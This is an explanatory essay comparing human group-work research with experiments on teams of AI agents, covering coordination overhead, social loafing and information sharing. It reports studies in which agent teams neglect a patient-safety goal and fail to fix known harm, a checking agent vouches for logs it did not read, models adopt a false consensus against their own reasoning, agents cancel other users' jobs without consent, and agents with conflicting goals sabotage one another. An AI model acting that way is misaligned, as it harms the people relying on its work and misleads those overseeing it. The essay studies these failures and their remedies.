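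Software managers know this problem from Frederick Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. Brooks, who had led the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project, and teaching them takes time from the people already doing the work. Someone also has to divide the work up again, and more pairs of people have to keep in touch.

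Whether a project finishes later depends on the numbers. Suppose five programmers have 40 person-weeks of work left, which would take them eight weeks, and their manager adds three people. While learning, each newcomer contributes nothing and takes up half of one colleague's time, so the team does 3.5 person-weeks of work per week instead of 5.

- If learning takes four weeks, the team does 14 person-weeks of work in that time, and eight people then finish the remaining 26 in just over three weeks. The project ends after 7.3 weeks, slightly early.
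- If learning takes six weeks, the project ends after 8.4 weeks, later than it would have without the newcomers.

The manager pays for more labour in both cases: 58 person-weeks in the first and 67 in the second, instead of 40.

Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification, and later research has narrowed it. In 1991 Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick published a detailed computer simulation of software projects. They concluded that adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but doesn't always make it later. In 2016 Ingo Scholtes and two colleagues analysed 58 open-source projects and found that output per developer fell as teams grew. This matches Ringelmann's result but doesn't confirm Brooks's law, because a team whose members each produce less may still produce more in total. The fall may also partly reflect the many volunteers who join a popular project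 and contribute very little.

### Testing Amdahl's law on agents

None of these formulas includes anything specific to people, so they may apply to agents too. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. A distributed system is a set of computers that share a job by exchanging messages, and engineers have studied for decades how such systems slow down. The paper appeared as a preprint in March and in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November. The journal abstract states the conclusions more firmly than the preprint does, according to Frontier's *Language model teams as distributed systems* (2026), a summary in an index of new research.

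In the preprint, teams of one to five agents wrote small programs, such as a library of mathematical functions. Every team used copies of a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each job had 20 subtasks, and each subtask was one function to write. The researchers varied how many of the functions depended on earlier ones. Amdahl's law then gives the greatest possible speed-up for a team of five:

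| Job | Subtasks that form a chain | Independent subtasks | Divisible fraction | Limit for five agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 18 | 0.9 | 3.6 times as fast |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.7 times |
| Highly serial | 16 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 times |

In the first experiment, a program assigned the subtasks before the agents started and gave each chain to a single agent. As Amdahl's law predicts, highly parallel jobs gained most from extra agents, and highly serial jobs gained almost nothing. But even on the highly parallel jobs, teams were typically only 2.2 times as fast as one agent, significantly below the limit. Teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of this shortfall. Claude teams, analyzed separately, did not fall measurably short.

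This is only weak evidence for Amdahl's law. Almost any theory predicts that agents gain less when they have to wait for one another, and because the law sets an upper limit, only a team that beat the limit could have contradicted it. The shortfall on parallel jobs is more informative because it points to overhead that the law leaves out, such as waiting for the slowest member. In each round of work, the slowest agent in these teams typically finished 2.6 seconds after the average one.

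On highly serial jobs, teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent but were only 1.13 times as fast.

### Letting agents share out the work themselves

In the second experiment, the agents had to claim subtasks themselves and could see a list of who was doing what. The median team worked at 0.88 times the speed of a single agent, compared with 1.36 times for teams with assigned subtasks. Larger teams used more tokens but were no faster.

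Mieczkowski and colleagues traced the slowdown to agents that interfered with one another. Agents edited the same file at once, overwrote files that others had written, or started on a function before the functions it relied on existed. The median run had 19 failed program tests, compared with 4 when the work was assigned in advance. In one run, three Gemini agents claimed the same function in the first round, and one planned to round numbers to two decimal places and another to three.

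The agents also spent a lot of time talking. In one Gemini run, 45% of the replies achieved nothing. An idle agent kept announcing that it was free and congratulating its colleague on each finished task. In a team of four Claude agents, one reported in 13 consecutive rounds that it was still blocked, using the same words each time.

When agents chose their own work, a fast agent could take over subtasks that a slow one had not started, which cut the typical wait for the slowest member from 2.6 to 1.4 seconds. On these jobs, that gain was far too small to make up for the conflicts.

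The true result for self-organizing teams may be worse than 0.88. The researchers repeated runs that failed to finish within the allowed number of rounds, and left out those that still failed. All 91 repeats were for self-organizing teams, and 60 of them were for GPT-5.2. On the other hand, the subtasks were tiny. If writing a function takes a few seconds, even a short discussion about who should write it adds a lot to the total time. The same discussion would hardly matter for subtasks that take an hour.

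Sharing work differently seems to avoid much of the loss. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mirhoseini, 2026) describes a team with no lead agent, in which agents take tasks from a common queue and publish each finding as soon as they have it. On long programming jobs the team ran up to 2.49 times as fast as the single-agent software it builds on, and it was more accurate than every alternative tested, including teams with a lead agent.

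Both systems let agents choose their own tasks, so self-organization alone can't explain why Mieczkowski's teams were slow. Timing may be part of the reason, because their agents acted in simultaneous rounds and three of them could claim the same task before any saw that the others wanted it. With a queue that agents use one at a time, the first claim removes the task. But the jobs and models also differed, and no experiment has yet changed only the timing.

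### More agents, more disagreement

The programming teams had at most five members, but *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) tested groups of 4 to 128 agents. Each group had to identify a hidden flag from a list of 28 countries. Every agent saw a piece covering one sixteenth of the flag and made a first guess. The agents then talked in randomly chosen pairs, where one named a country and gave a one-sentence reason while the other listened. Each agent remembered at most the last eight messages it had heard.

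With GPT-4o agents, the average share who ended with the right country was highest in groups of 16 and lower in larger ones. In all the groups, talking improved on the agents' first guesses. What changed with size was the way groups failed. The ranges below show how the results vary with the exact definition of agreement:

| Agents | Group agrees on the right country | Group agrees on a wrong country | Group splits into rival camps |
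|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

In one game the hidden flag was France's. A piece with any blue rules out Peru, whose flag is red and white, but a piece with only red and white fits both countries. The group of four had too little evidence to identify the flag. The group of 16 agreed on France, and the group of 64 split between France and Peru.

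Pavlova and Tanaka explain this with a mathematical model in which some agents see a piece that convinces them of an answer and ignore what others say, while the rest copy whomever they hear. In one version, 29% of pieces convince an agent of the right country and 16% convince it of a rival. The chance that nobody is sure of the right answer falls from about 25% in a group of four (0.71^4) to 0.4% in a group of 16. But the chance that somebody is sure of the wrong answer rises from 50% to 94%. When a group has agents sure of each answer, neither side can persuade the other, and both keep persuading undecided agents.

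The model accounts for the split better than for the peak. With a fixed mix of evidence, it predicts no fall in average accuracy as the group grows. It produced a peak only when the researchers used the mix they had measured in each game, and that peak was at 32 agents rather than 16.

The number 16 is uncertain for other reasons too. There were only about 40 games at each size, so the percentages in the table could easily be off by about eight points, and chance could explain the fall from about 50% correct agreement to about 40%. The shift from agreeing on a wrong answer to splitting is too large to be explained by chance. Shaw, writing for NTT Research, cautions in *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* that the exact number is also specific to this task, model and way of communicating. The eight-message memory may matter a great deal, because it can hold a message from every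 other member of a group of eight, but from only 6% of the others in a group of 128.

Good evidence can also have less effect in a larger group. In another part of the experiment, the researchers gave one eighth of the agents in each group a piece that clearly identified the flag. This raised accuracy by 40 percentage points in groups of eight but by only about 17 points in groups of 128.

Larger groups don't always split. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, reports an experiment in which randomly paired agents earned a reward for choosing the same word. Larger populations were more predictable, and above a certain size they settled on the same word almost every time. That size ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. The agents had no private evidence to defend, which may be why no lasting camps formed. Neither experiment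 supports a general rule about how many agents are too many.

### Eighty agents build a game

Unlike a flag, which has one right answer, a large software project has many parts that have to work together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. To change the shared code, an agent had to open a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only when someone merges it.

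Agents merged a smaller share of their proposed changes as the groups grew, and the share fell steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. The changes often conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them. Delays make this worse, because the longer a change waits, the more the code around it may have changed.

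Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, largely because they worked on mostly separate files. The typical agent wrote nearly everything in the files it worked on. Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, was the only one whose agents worked on the same files and still merged most of their changes. But code sharing was fairly low for every model, so the improvement was limited.

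Keeping to separate files is reasonable if the files have little to do with each other, and many human teams work this way, with one person responsible for each part. The risk is that the parts don't fit together. Anthropic's results can't show how much this mattered, because all the games were bad. They ran too fast or too slowly for people, and their interfaces were impossible to understand. The experiment therefore measures how well agents combined their changes, but gives no evidence that 80 agents built a better or worse game than ten.

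Giving the group a chief executive made little difference. Some groups received instructions that named one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it, while others received a list of roles such as artistic direction and play-testing. If the main problem had been coordination among the 3,160 possible pairs of 80 agents, a chief executive should have helped a lot. The bottleneck may have been the shared files, and a chief executive would help with those only by dividing up the code as well as the jobs.

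Team structure can matter more on other work. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of up to 13 percentage points from matching a ten-agent team's structure to its task.

Anthropic also tried a job that is much easier to divide. A team of 45 agents searched 15 open-source programs for security flaws, posted their findings on a forum and checked one another's work. Some agents built tools or specialized in particular kinds of flaw. The team found 266 flaws. Independent agents had found 21 with about a quarter of the tokens, but they had searched only the core parts of each program. Within those parts, the team and the independent agents found about the same number of flaws per token. The team could work together without much trouble because an agent that overlooks a flaw doesn't break another agent's work.

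### Where handovers break

Counting unmerged changes shows that coordination failed, but not at which step. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues examined the steps by reading 150 transcripts of agent teams, most of them working on programming or mathematics, and sorting the failures into 14 types. They then had a language model label more than 1,600 transcripts the same way.

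The 14 types form three groups. One covers faults in the system's design, such as agents that repeat finished steps or don't know when to stop. Another covers failures in checking, such as declaring a chess program finished when it doesn't follow the rules of chess. Single agents make both kinds of mistake too, so these failures aren't by themselves evidence against working in a team.

The remaining group of failures, those in communication between agents, bears most directly on coordination. An agent may fail to pass on information, ignore what another agent has told it, or guess when it should have asked. In one transcript, an agent that managed a phone's contacts learned from the documentation that the user name for logging in had to be a phone number, while the lead agent kept trying to log in with an email address. Either agent could have saved the task with one message, but the first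 didn't share what it had learned and the lead agent didn't ask why the attempts were failing.

The models in this study are old by the standards of late 2026. Many of the transcripts came from GPT-4o, released in 2024, and others from models of about the same age. The list of failure types is probably still useful, since Mieczkowski's agents also duplicated work and started tasks too early. The frequencies are less likely to hold, because a given failure can become much rarer within a single generation of models. For example, Anthropic's newer models merged changes that slightly older ones abandoned.

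### Which costs need human members

Agent teams show diminishing returns that look much like those of human groups. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, describes an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that using ten times as many agents helps only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. In general, n agents do about as well as one agent with n^λ times as many tokens, where λ is between 0.5 and 0.7. Economists have a similar measure of how much people working on the same problem "step on one another's toes".

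The same calculation gives a λ of 0.66 for Ringelmann's eight workers, which is inside Ord's range, and 0.86 for the real groups of six in the 1974 experiment. But the students in that experiment lost more through reduced effort than through poor coordination, and Ord's estimate doesn't depend on agents reducing their effort. Teams of people and teams of agents may therefore have similar losses for different reasons.

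When any work is divided, workers have to wait for earlier steps and can interfere with each other by changing the same thing at the same time. Computer engineers met both problems in processors, which don't get tired or bored, so neither problem depends on human traits. When AI agents have these problems, the cause is the same as in a human team, and the same remedies should work. Assigning the work in advance did help Mieczkowski's teams, as it would help people who kept editing the same document. However, it removed both the conflicts and the negotiating, so the experiment can't show how much each had hurt the teams.

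The time needed to bring in newcomers depends much more on whether they are humans or agents. A human programmer may need weeks to learn a project, partly from colleagues who have their own work to do. An agent can read the code in minutes, and a developer can copy an agent that already has the relevant material in its context. In the earlier example, three newcomers who needed no time to learn would have cut the project from eight weeks to five. Training time, one of Brooks's main reasons, therefore matters much less for agents, although they still have to divide the work and keep one another informed.

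Sending messages takes agents less effort than people in some ways, but it still takes some. Anthropic points out that human organizations may spend a lot of time in meetings before starting work, because agreeing on a plan takes less effort than doing the wrong thing. For an agent, explaining a task can take about as much effort as doing it. A long discussion may therefore be worthwhile among people but wasteful among agents, even if both groups have the same number of links between members.

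Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice in the same situation, which causes coordination problems that people have to a much lesser degree. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at once, and 18 of them created a branch, a separate working copy of the code, with the same name. Thirty programmers would have picked many different names without trying. Developers can reduce such collisions by starting agents one after another, so that each can see what the earlier ones have taken.

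## Reduced effort and divided loyalties

A team can coordinate well and still fall short of its potential because its members' goals differ from what the team needs. In social loafing, for example, people try less hard than they would alone. Free riding is the deliberate form of this, in which members hold back because they will share in the result anyway. Members may also work hard but for different people, as when several AI agents each act for their own user.

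### Clapping and shouting

In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979) asked male students to clap or cheer as loudly as they could for five seconds, alone or in groups of two, four or six. Sound pressure per person fell to 71% of the solo level in pairs, 51% in groups of four and 40% in groups of six.

These figures don't show that anyone tried less hard. When people make noise independently, their sound waves partly cancel, so the total pressure grows only with the square root of the number of people. If everyone shouted at full strength, the pressure per person would be 1/√n of the solo level, or 71%, 50% and 41% for groups of two, four and six, which is almost exactly what the sound meter recorded. Latane and colleagues recognized that cancellation and poor timing might explain some of the loss, and they designed a second experiment to rule these out.

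This time 36 students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of shouting, so they could hear neither one another nor themselves. On some trials, one student heard that others would shout too, while the others heard that only that student should shout. Because only one person shouted, cancellation couldn't reduce the sound. Students still shouted less when they believed they had partners, at 82% of their solo level with one partner and 74% with five.

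The design also fixed a weakness in the earlier rope-pulling experiment with fake partners. People who weren't pulling had stood and watched, so a bigger group meant a smaller audience. The students might have pulled harder alone because more people were watching them. Latane and colleagues kept the audience the same size throughout.

### Why people try less

In 1993 Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined the results of 78 studies of social loafing. On average, people working in a group scored 0.44 standard deviations lower than people working alone. If effort follows a bell curve, the average group member tries less hard than about two thirds of people who work alone.

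They explained it with an expectancy-value account. People work hard if they expect their effort to improve their performance, expect that performance to bring about some result, and value the result. The three factors multiply, so motivation is close to zero if any one of them is. Working in a group weakens the second factor, because a member's performance has to make a difference to the group's, and the group's success has to bring that member something.

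Economists describe free riding in a similar way. Suppose an extra hour of work earns $60, and the person doing it would want at least $20. Someone who works alone keeps the $60 and does the work. In a team of two that shares its earnings equally, the person gets $30 and still does it. In a team of four, the person gets $15 and doesn't do it, although the team would have gained $60.

Four things had an especially large effect on loafing in the 78 studies: whether anyone could evaluate the individual's contribution, how well people expected their co-workers to do, how meaningful the task was, and culture. Loafing was weaker among women and in Eastern countries, and absent in groups that members valued highly. Simply Psychology's *Social Loafing in Psychology* gives one explanation, that people can "hide in the crowd" when nobody can evaluate them individually. In 1981 the researchers who had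 run the shouting experiments found that students didn't loaf in groups if they believed the experimenter could measure each person's noise separately.

People also try less when their effort can't change the result. Norbert Kerr and Steven Bruun tested this in 1983 by changing how a group's score depended on its members. The weaker members tried less when only the best member's score counted, and the stronger members tried less when only the worst member's score counted. So on disjunctive tasks, where it is fair to compare a group with its best member, much of the loafing may be harmless, because the group loses little if people who were unlikely to find the answer stop looking for it. It loses much more if the best member holds back too, for example because nobody will know who solved the problem.

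### When people try harder

People sometimes work harder in a group than alone, for example to make up for co-workers whom they expect to do badly on a task that matters to them. This is called social compensation. In experiments that Williams and Karau published in 1991, students listed uses for an everyday object. Those who expected a poor partner and thought the task important listed more uses when their ideas went into a joint total than when the experimenter counted each person's ideas separately.

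Weaker members may also try harder in a group than they would alone. In the 1920s the German psychologist Otto Köhler had members of a Berlin rowing club lift weights until they were exhausted. When two men lifted one heavy bar together, neither could go on after the other stopped, and the weaker man often lasted longer than he had alone. The gain was largest when the partners differed moderately in strength.

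The expectancy-value account fits both findings, because in each case the group's success depends on the person's effort. But how people respond to a weak partner depends on why the partner is doing badly, as well as how badly. Kerr found that people cut back when a partner could do the work but chose not to, apparently because they didn't want to be exploited.

### Whether agents have any effort to save

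An agent doesn't get tired or bored, so it lacks the most obvious human reason for loafing. A fall in output per agent isn't evidence of loafing. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that as groups grow, agents in debates lose far more output per member than human groups do, but it describes the similarity as a structural analogy and does not claim that the agents are social loafing.

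However, a developer can give an agent something to gain by not helping. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested the economists' account by giving agents explicit payoffs. An agent could answer its own question for a reward of 0.35, or pay a fee to find out which option in another agent's problem was unsafe. With a fee of 0.10, an agent that helped gave up 0.45 in total, including the reward it missed. Its help earned the pair a further 1.00, and Malenfant varied how much went to the helper. Helping therefore always benefited the pair, but at this fee it benefited the helper only if its share was above 45%.

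GPT-5.6 Sol behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. It always helped when it would have gained slightly and never when it would have lost slightly. Nemotron-3 Ultra did nearly the same. But Fable 5 helped in 98% of the cases where helping left it worse off, even though it could work out the payoffs perfectly. Without scripted partners, Fable 5 helped less often, and its rate of helping fell from 56% with no fee to zero at a fee of 0.40.

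The models that withheld help had correctly worked out what served the goal they were given, so the result is better evidence of how they follow payoffs than of reluctance to work. Agents in ordinary teams don't usually have private payoffs. If they contribute too little, the cause is probably how the developer divided the work, what other agents told them, or how they were trained.

### Checks that each agent leaves to another

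An agent may skip a check because it seems to be someone else's job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this by having agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, catching enough of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals.

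In some runs a single agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight programming agents that couldn't message each other. With Mythos Preview, the programs built by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than those built by single agents. The difference was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but at most 5 for the less capable Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. Missing cases saved money, so the teams did worse on the safety goal and better on the cost goal.

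To find out why, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The gap shrank as the researchers adjusted for each behaviour in turn:

| Adjusted for | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 points |
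| Testing | 18 points |
| Testing and noticing harm | 17 points |
| Testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it | 4 points |

Skipped tests account for only a modest part of the gap. More of it is associated with agents not trying to fix a known problem. But trying to fix the program is the behaviour closest to the final score, so it would predict that score well under almost any explanation. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have affected its judgments.

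Each witness to an emergency feels less obliged to act because others are present, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The most effective remedies for the agents fit this idea. For three of the five models, naming one programming agent as safety lead, with the power to change any file, brought the team's performance close to that of a single agent. Adding a written statement of the safety requirements made the remedy work for all five. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work.

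Another, more mundane explanation is that the programming agents work at the same time, and none of them can test the whole program until the others have finished. A safety lead whose job is to test the whole program therefore has a reason to wait. The agents may also have been following instructions, since training teaches models to stick closely to their assignment. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that this is often the safe thing to do.

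The pattern was weaker on a second task, building a program that recommends news articles. The gap ranged from 3 to 17 points, and the same three behaviours consistently explained part of it for only one of the five models.

*EAIR* (2026), a classification of risks in companies' agent teams, calls this problem a "verification vacuum". A required check has no clear owner, so each agent's records point to another agent and nobody does the check. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes something closer to loafing, in which a model that has to check many teammates' logs for misconduct may read only some of the logs and then vouch for them all.

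### Copying a partner's answer

An agent that adopts a partner's answer may have skipped the work of finding its own. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, call this cognitive loafing. They gave models a problem together with a wrong answer that other AI models had supposedly agreed on. When two simulated peers endorsed the wrong answer, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 100% to 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong answer, however many peers endorsed it.

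But the models had often done the work. In one condition with two peers, their reasoning scored 0.68 for validity, while only 23% of their final answers were right. A model that derives the correct answer and then reports a different one has conformed without saving any effort. Shehata and Li acknowledge that their measure can't separate conformity from diffusion of responsibility. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that models loaf, though it is good evidence that some give in to a false consensus.

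### Training that rewards only the team

The clearest case of agents contributing too little comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes whatever led to a reward more likely. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, examined a method that trains two agents together on mathematics. One agent plans, the other carries out the steps, and the only reward depends on their final answer.

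As training went on, the second agent often returned a blank or repeated what the planner had written. To measure each agent's influence, the researchers hid its message from the model and checked how much the next step changed. Both agents had considerable influence at first, but by the end the second agent's was close to zero, and the pair had in effect become a single agent.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides the reward for a conversation by the number of turns to avoid favouring long conversations. If two conversations reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four, each turn of the shorter one gets twice as much credit. Conversations with blank or copied replies tended to be shorter early in training, so the method reinforced them.

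They argue that the same bias applies to wrong answers, but their formula implies the opposite. It divides penalties too, so it penalizes each turn of a short failure more than each turn of a long one. The formula therefore favours laziness only when the pair succeeds. This may be one reason removing the division helped but didn't solve the problem.

A better remedy was to reward each message for its influence on what came next as well. The researchers also trained the second agent to discard its earlier work and start again when it had gone wrong. They compared these agents with a single agent, using two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model and averaging over seven mathematics tests:

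| Model size | Single agent | Pair with the original training | Pair with the corrected training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55.1 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion parameters | 58.1 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

The pair went from worse than a single agent to better than one. Some of the gain came from the ability to start again, but rewarding influence mattered more on the four tests where the researchers removed one change at a time. The models were small ones from 2024, and the result may not hold for larger ones.

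*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that a shared reward gives both agents the same signal even if one of them contributed little. This comes closest to the human cause of reduced effort, since people loaf when nobody can tell who did what. Crediting individual contributions helps with both agents and people.

This still differs from human loafing in two ways. The planner and its partner are the same network with different instructions, so neither saves effort by leaving work to the other. A person who loafs is responding to the present group and may stop as soon as someone is watching, whereas a trained agent keeps the habit in every later team.

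A shared reward doesn't always make agents lazy. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system that trains every agent on one collective reward, without individual credit, and lets the agents learn their own roles. It cites earlier work on the computer game StarCraft in which agents trained only on the team's reward did as well as agents whose training worked out each one's contribution.

### Covering for an unreliable agent

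Agents sometimes do something that resembles social compensation. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) had four copies of a small GPT-5.4 model run a simulated kitchen and secretly instructed one to misbehave about 30% of the time. When that agent promised one thing and did another, its teammates changed their own plans to cover the gap in 48% of the messages in which they tried to correct the problem.

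These agents changed tasks, but the experiment doesn't show that they worked harder than they would have with a reliable partner. Teams with no troublemaker served 37.5% fewer soups when the researchers told agents to identify who was causing a breakdown. Making members accountable is a standard remedy for human loafing, but among agents it can use up time they need for the work.

The evidence for social loafing in agent teams is thin. The shouting experiment would be easy to repeat with agents. A developer could give an agent the same job many times, tell it in half the runs that four other agents are working on it too, and count its searches and checks in each run. None of the experiments described here does that, so it is still unclear whether merely believing that others are helping makes an agent do less.

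### Agents that serve different people

So far the members of each team have had a common task. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each serve a different user and have to share something, such as a budget or a calendar. Two of the three researchers did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that receives every user's request. The teams' agents could send each other messages. In three of the four environments, the results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were as follows:

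| Environment | Measure | Model | One agent per user | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the maximum | Opus 5 | 30% | 64% |
| | | Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% |
| Programmers share a queue for testing and merging code | Value of merged changes, as a share of the maximum | Opus 5 | 81% | 92% |
| | | Sonnet 5 | 78% | 93% |
| Patients share a clinic's calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | Opus 5 | 71% | 84% |
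| | | Sonnet 5 | 65% | 74% |

In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as the teams did. The researchers have released, or plan to release, 74 of their 77 scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench, leaving out the three about merging code.

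The coordinator is a different baseline from the best member. It receives every user's request and can weigh one against another, while each member of the team starts with only its own user's request. The experiment therefore measures what is lost by dividing the users among separate agents. It can't show whether a team does worse than its best member, because no member had the coordinator's job.

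Sharing the computing budget produced the result that looks most like loafing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%, or from about 2.6 active agents per team to 1.6. For GPT-5.6 Sol the share fell from 82% to 25%. But the larger teams faced different scenarios, and an agent may have had good reason to wait when the budget was too small for everyone's jobs.

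The teams seem to have lacked someone to decide which jobs to drop. Opus 5 agents never cancelled or shrank another user's job without consent, while GPT and Qwen agents did so an average of four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. This suggests that both selfishness and too much restraint hurt the group, although few users would want someone else's agent to cancel their work. Adding an agent with no jobs of its own to direct the others helped at every team size. When that agent was also told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not.

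The remedies in the other environments were more specific:

- **Merging code.** Teams rarely merged the most valuable changes first. When the agents learned the release manager's order of priority and the director's first message dropped the last change on the list, teams of both models reached 97% of the maximum.
- **The clinic.** Agents tended to offer urgent patients a later appointment or a place on a waiting list instead of moving a routine appointment. In the scenarios that spread a patient's details over several calls, some agent had all the facts for 80% of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed to help. Stricter instructions to book the patient the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call raised success to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5.
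- **Personal assistants.** Other agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it in only 47% to 67% of cases before it paid. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again. Letting only one agent pay made almost no difference.

Some of these teams beat the coordinator, but the comparison favours the teams. The clinic's coordinator, for example, didn't have the stricter booking instructions and might also have improved with them. The fixes are better evidence of what went wrong. Most told agents what mattered to the group or made sure a message arrived, and none required agents to care less about their own users. Divided loyalties gave the agents more to negotiate, but much of the loss came from ordinary failures to decide, read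 and act.

The users' requests in these scenarios left room for compromise. When Anthropic gave agents incompatible goals, the agents sabotaged one another, although 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

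## Information that members hold but do not share

In the meal scenarios, the agents passed on a user's special request, but the agent that placed the order often didn't read it in time. Many groups fail earlier, because the member who knows something important doesn't mention it. Psychologists study this failure with hidden profiles, which are decision tasks where the facts everyone has favour a wrong option, and the group can find the right one by sharing facts that only single members hold.

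No member can solve a hidden profile alone, so the best member is usually as wrong as everyone else, and the at-least-one-correct score is close to zero. This makes the best member a poor benchmark, so researchers compare the group with one person or agent who has all the facts. A group that solves a hidden profile has done something none of its members could have done alone, like the groups in Lorge and Solomon's two-stage puzzles.

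### Three ways out of a village

In an example from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026), four village leaders have to choose where to evacuate their village after heavy rain. The options are West City, East Town and North Hill.

| Who knows it | Fact |
|---|---|
| Everyone | A bridge over the river leads to West City |
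| Everyone | A tunnel leads to East Town |
| Everyone | A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill |
| Everyone | West City's hotels are ready and have supplies |
| Everyone | East Town offers shelter and volunteers |
| Everyone | North Hill's school is usable but lacks privacy |
| Everyone | A mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill |
| Leader 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
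| Leader 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute |
| Leader 3 | The supply truck was heading to the tunnel |
| Leader 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck |

The seven shared facts make North Hill look like the worst choice. But if the river is just below the bridge and more water is coming, the bridge will flood. If the truck was heading to the tunnel and a fire is blocking the truck, the way to East Town is probably closed. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by the driveway.

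The private facts work in pairs, so one silent leader can spoil the decision. If nobody mentions where the truck was going, the leaders can't tell where the fire is, and East Town still looks safe. If each leader has a 70% chance of mentioning their private fact, all four facts will come up only 24% of the time.

### What human groups talk about

The research began with Stasser and Titus's *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Groups of students chose a student body president from invented candidates, one of whom was the best given all the information. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate, but only 18% did when the researchers divided the information among members to create a hidden profile.

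Splitting information among a group's members can mislead all of them. Suppose candidate A has four good points and candidate B has three. Each member learns all three of B's good points but only two of A's, so B looks better to every member although A is better overall.

In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles from 25 years of research. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts. They also mentioned more of the shared facts than of the private ones, by about two standard deviations. Groups made better decisions when they mentioned more of the private facts, and this mattered more than how much of the discussion those facts took up. Whether people met in person or typed to each other made no difference.

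Groups may search harder if they think they can find an answer. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (Stasser and Stewart, 1992), students read a murder mystery and discussed it in groups. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to identify the murderer, and others believed they didn't. When the crucial clues were not given to every member, the groups that thought they could solve the case named the right suspect more often than the others.

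### Why private facts have so little effect

Part of the explanation is probability. Any member can mention a shared fact, but only one can mention a private fact. If each of four people independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a shared fact comes up 76% of the time and a private fact 30% of the time. In a group of seven, the shared fact comes up 92% of the time and the private fact still only 30%. This gap would exist even if nobody preferred one kind of fact to the other.

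People also defend the option they liked at first. Stasser and Titus proposed that members tend to bring up facts that support it. In a hidden profile, those are mostly facts everyone already knows. Members may also negotiate over their preferences instead of discussing the facts. The right option then loses because hardly anyone starts out supporting it.

Facts seem more trustworthy when other people can confirm them, an effect psychologists call social validation. If one leader says that East Town has volunteers, three others can agree, but nobody can confirm a report of a fire that only one leader knows about.

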